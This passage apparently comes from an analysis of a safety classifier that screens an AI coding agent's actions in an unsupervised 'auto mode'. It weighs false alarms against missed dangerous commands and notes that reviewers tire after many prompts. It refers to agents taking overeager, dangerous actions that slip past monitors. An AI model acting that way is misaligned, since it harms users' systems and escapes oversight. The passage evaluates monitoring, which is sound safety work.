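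Wrong blocks can still outnumber correct ones, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that one action in a thousand is overeager. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would catch 83 of the 100 overeager ones and also block about 400 harmless ones. All of the blocks at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, could be false alarms. About 10% of its sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10).

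False confidence is harder to measure. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents work for hours without supervision, and an agent that runs longer has more chances to do damage. In the tester study, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. The classifier is therefore much safer than someone who approves nearly everything, but it may be no safer than a careful user.

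Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For these reviews to work, teams have to keep them rare and separate from routine prompts, because testers who had already answered fifty prompts caught only about one in twenty dangerous commands.
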